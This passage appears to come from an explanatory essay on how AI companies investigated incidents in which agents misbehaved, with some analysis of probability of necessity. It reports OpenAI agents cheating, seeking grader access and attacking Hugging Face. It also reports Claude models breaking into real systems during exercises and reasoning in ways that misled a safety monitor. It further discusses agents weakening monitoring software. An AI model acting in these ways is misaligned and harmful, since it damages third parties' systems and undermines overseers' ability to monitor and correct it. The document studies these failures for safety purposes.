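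There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

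The investigation did find a candidate cause that would be easy to test: the agents' false belief that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could already have passed by submitting improperly obtained answers. The analysis found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour were seeking information about the grader or access to it.

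An obvious test would be to run the same prompt with an added sentence explaining how the grading worked, but neither report describes one. The sentence might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but not the cheating, so the result would depend on which of the two counted as the failure.

Individual agents are poor candidates for a necessary cause. One agent started the main message board, but others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. If the founder had never run, the other agents would probably have used that board or started a new one. The founder's PN is therefore probably low even though the attack grew out of its board, which makes this another case of pre-emption.

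### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other reviews. Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had given Claude a security exercise and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and Claude broke into real systems.

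In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task. It also says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

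Anthropic changed its mind partly because of a set of reruns. It restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and, in some reruns, edited the evidence they saw.

| Model | What it did in the incident | Change in the reruns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Attacked while calling its surroundings a simulation | Clearer signs that the internet was real | Little change, until the evidence was unambiguous |
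| Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed that a real company was a permitted target | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised that its target was real | New random draws | It carried on in most reruns |

For Mythos 5, the PN of the ambiguity in its surroundings depends on the alternative it is compared with. The PN is low if the alternative is somewhat clearer evidence, because the model would usually have attacked anyway, but high if the alternative is unambiguous evidence. The July explanation was therefore more incomplete than false.

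The third row shows the risk of judging a model by one transcript. The research model looked the most responsible of the three because it stopped, but the reruns suggest that it stopped by luck.

*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article by the IT firm noze, describes another test, in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without its original context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised this in only 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, and something earlier in the model's long run must have stopped it from doing so.

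The model's reasoning misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Reasoning in a transcript could likewise mislead an investigator who asks a language model to find the decisive step, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with the reasoning removed.

noze also reports Anthropic's own reservations. The reruns did not reproduce the original environment, and automated graders judged most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, which is a reason to be cautious about turning those rates into a PN.

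Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't calculate a PN from these rates, but the bounds for a perfect experiment would put the PN of Mythos 5's weights between 0.63 and 0.88, with a newer model as the contrast. These bounds apply only to the simulation. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

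The configuration error that left the internet connection open is easier to judge. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended, and it is hard to see how they could have. That gives the error a PN of about 1, but the error doesn't explain why Claude attacked once it was online.

Anthropic searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding this reasoning. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is the closest any of these investigations came to testing a training cause by experiment. The result shows that extra training can help, but not what in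 the original training caused the problem, just as GPT-4o's improved prompt didn't show that the old prompt was at fault.

### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

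Under the proposal, investigators would examine causes much more directly than the OpenAI investigation did. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the causes. They would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

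At OpenAI, the investigators got interviews and transcripts, but no access to the main model and no mandate to study training. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. It is not yet clear whether METR will be able to test training data at Anthropic.

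### Which causes could the companies settle?

The clearest answers came from changes that a company could make and undo quickly. xAI could delete a line from a prompt, OpenAI could restore an old model, and Anthropic could correct a server setting. Each had an obvious comparison, usually the version running before the trouble began. The two investigations of agents in 2026 were harder because there was no earlier version of the same test in which the agents behaved well. The investigators had to create a comparison, such as a test with clearer evidence or a production prompt, and the answer depended on their choice.

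Wherever training was a serious candidate, its role remained at least partly unresolved. The companies could show that a model version was at fault, or that a behavior had become more common during training, but none reported retraining the failed model with the suspected cause removed, which would be very expensive for models of this size.

Investigators can be unsure even what kind of explanation to look for. Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken the software that monitors it. It might only have been too persistent in finishing its task, or it might have been trying to avoid oversight. To help tell these apart, the company could rerun the task with the monitoring no longer in the way. If the agent was only being too persistent, it should then leave the monitoring alone.

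None of these investigations seems to have reported a probability of necessity, or any other probability of causation. For the prompt passages in Grok and the edited evidence in Claude's reruns, the companies probably had most of the counts they needed and could have published bounds with little extra work. Bounds would be harder to get for the Hugging Face attack, because its agents influenced one another for days. Each replay would require running the whole group again against a copy of Hugging Face's systems, and estimating a recurrence rate would take many replays.
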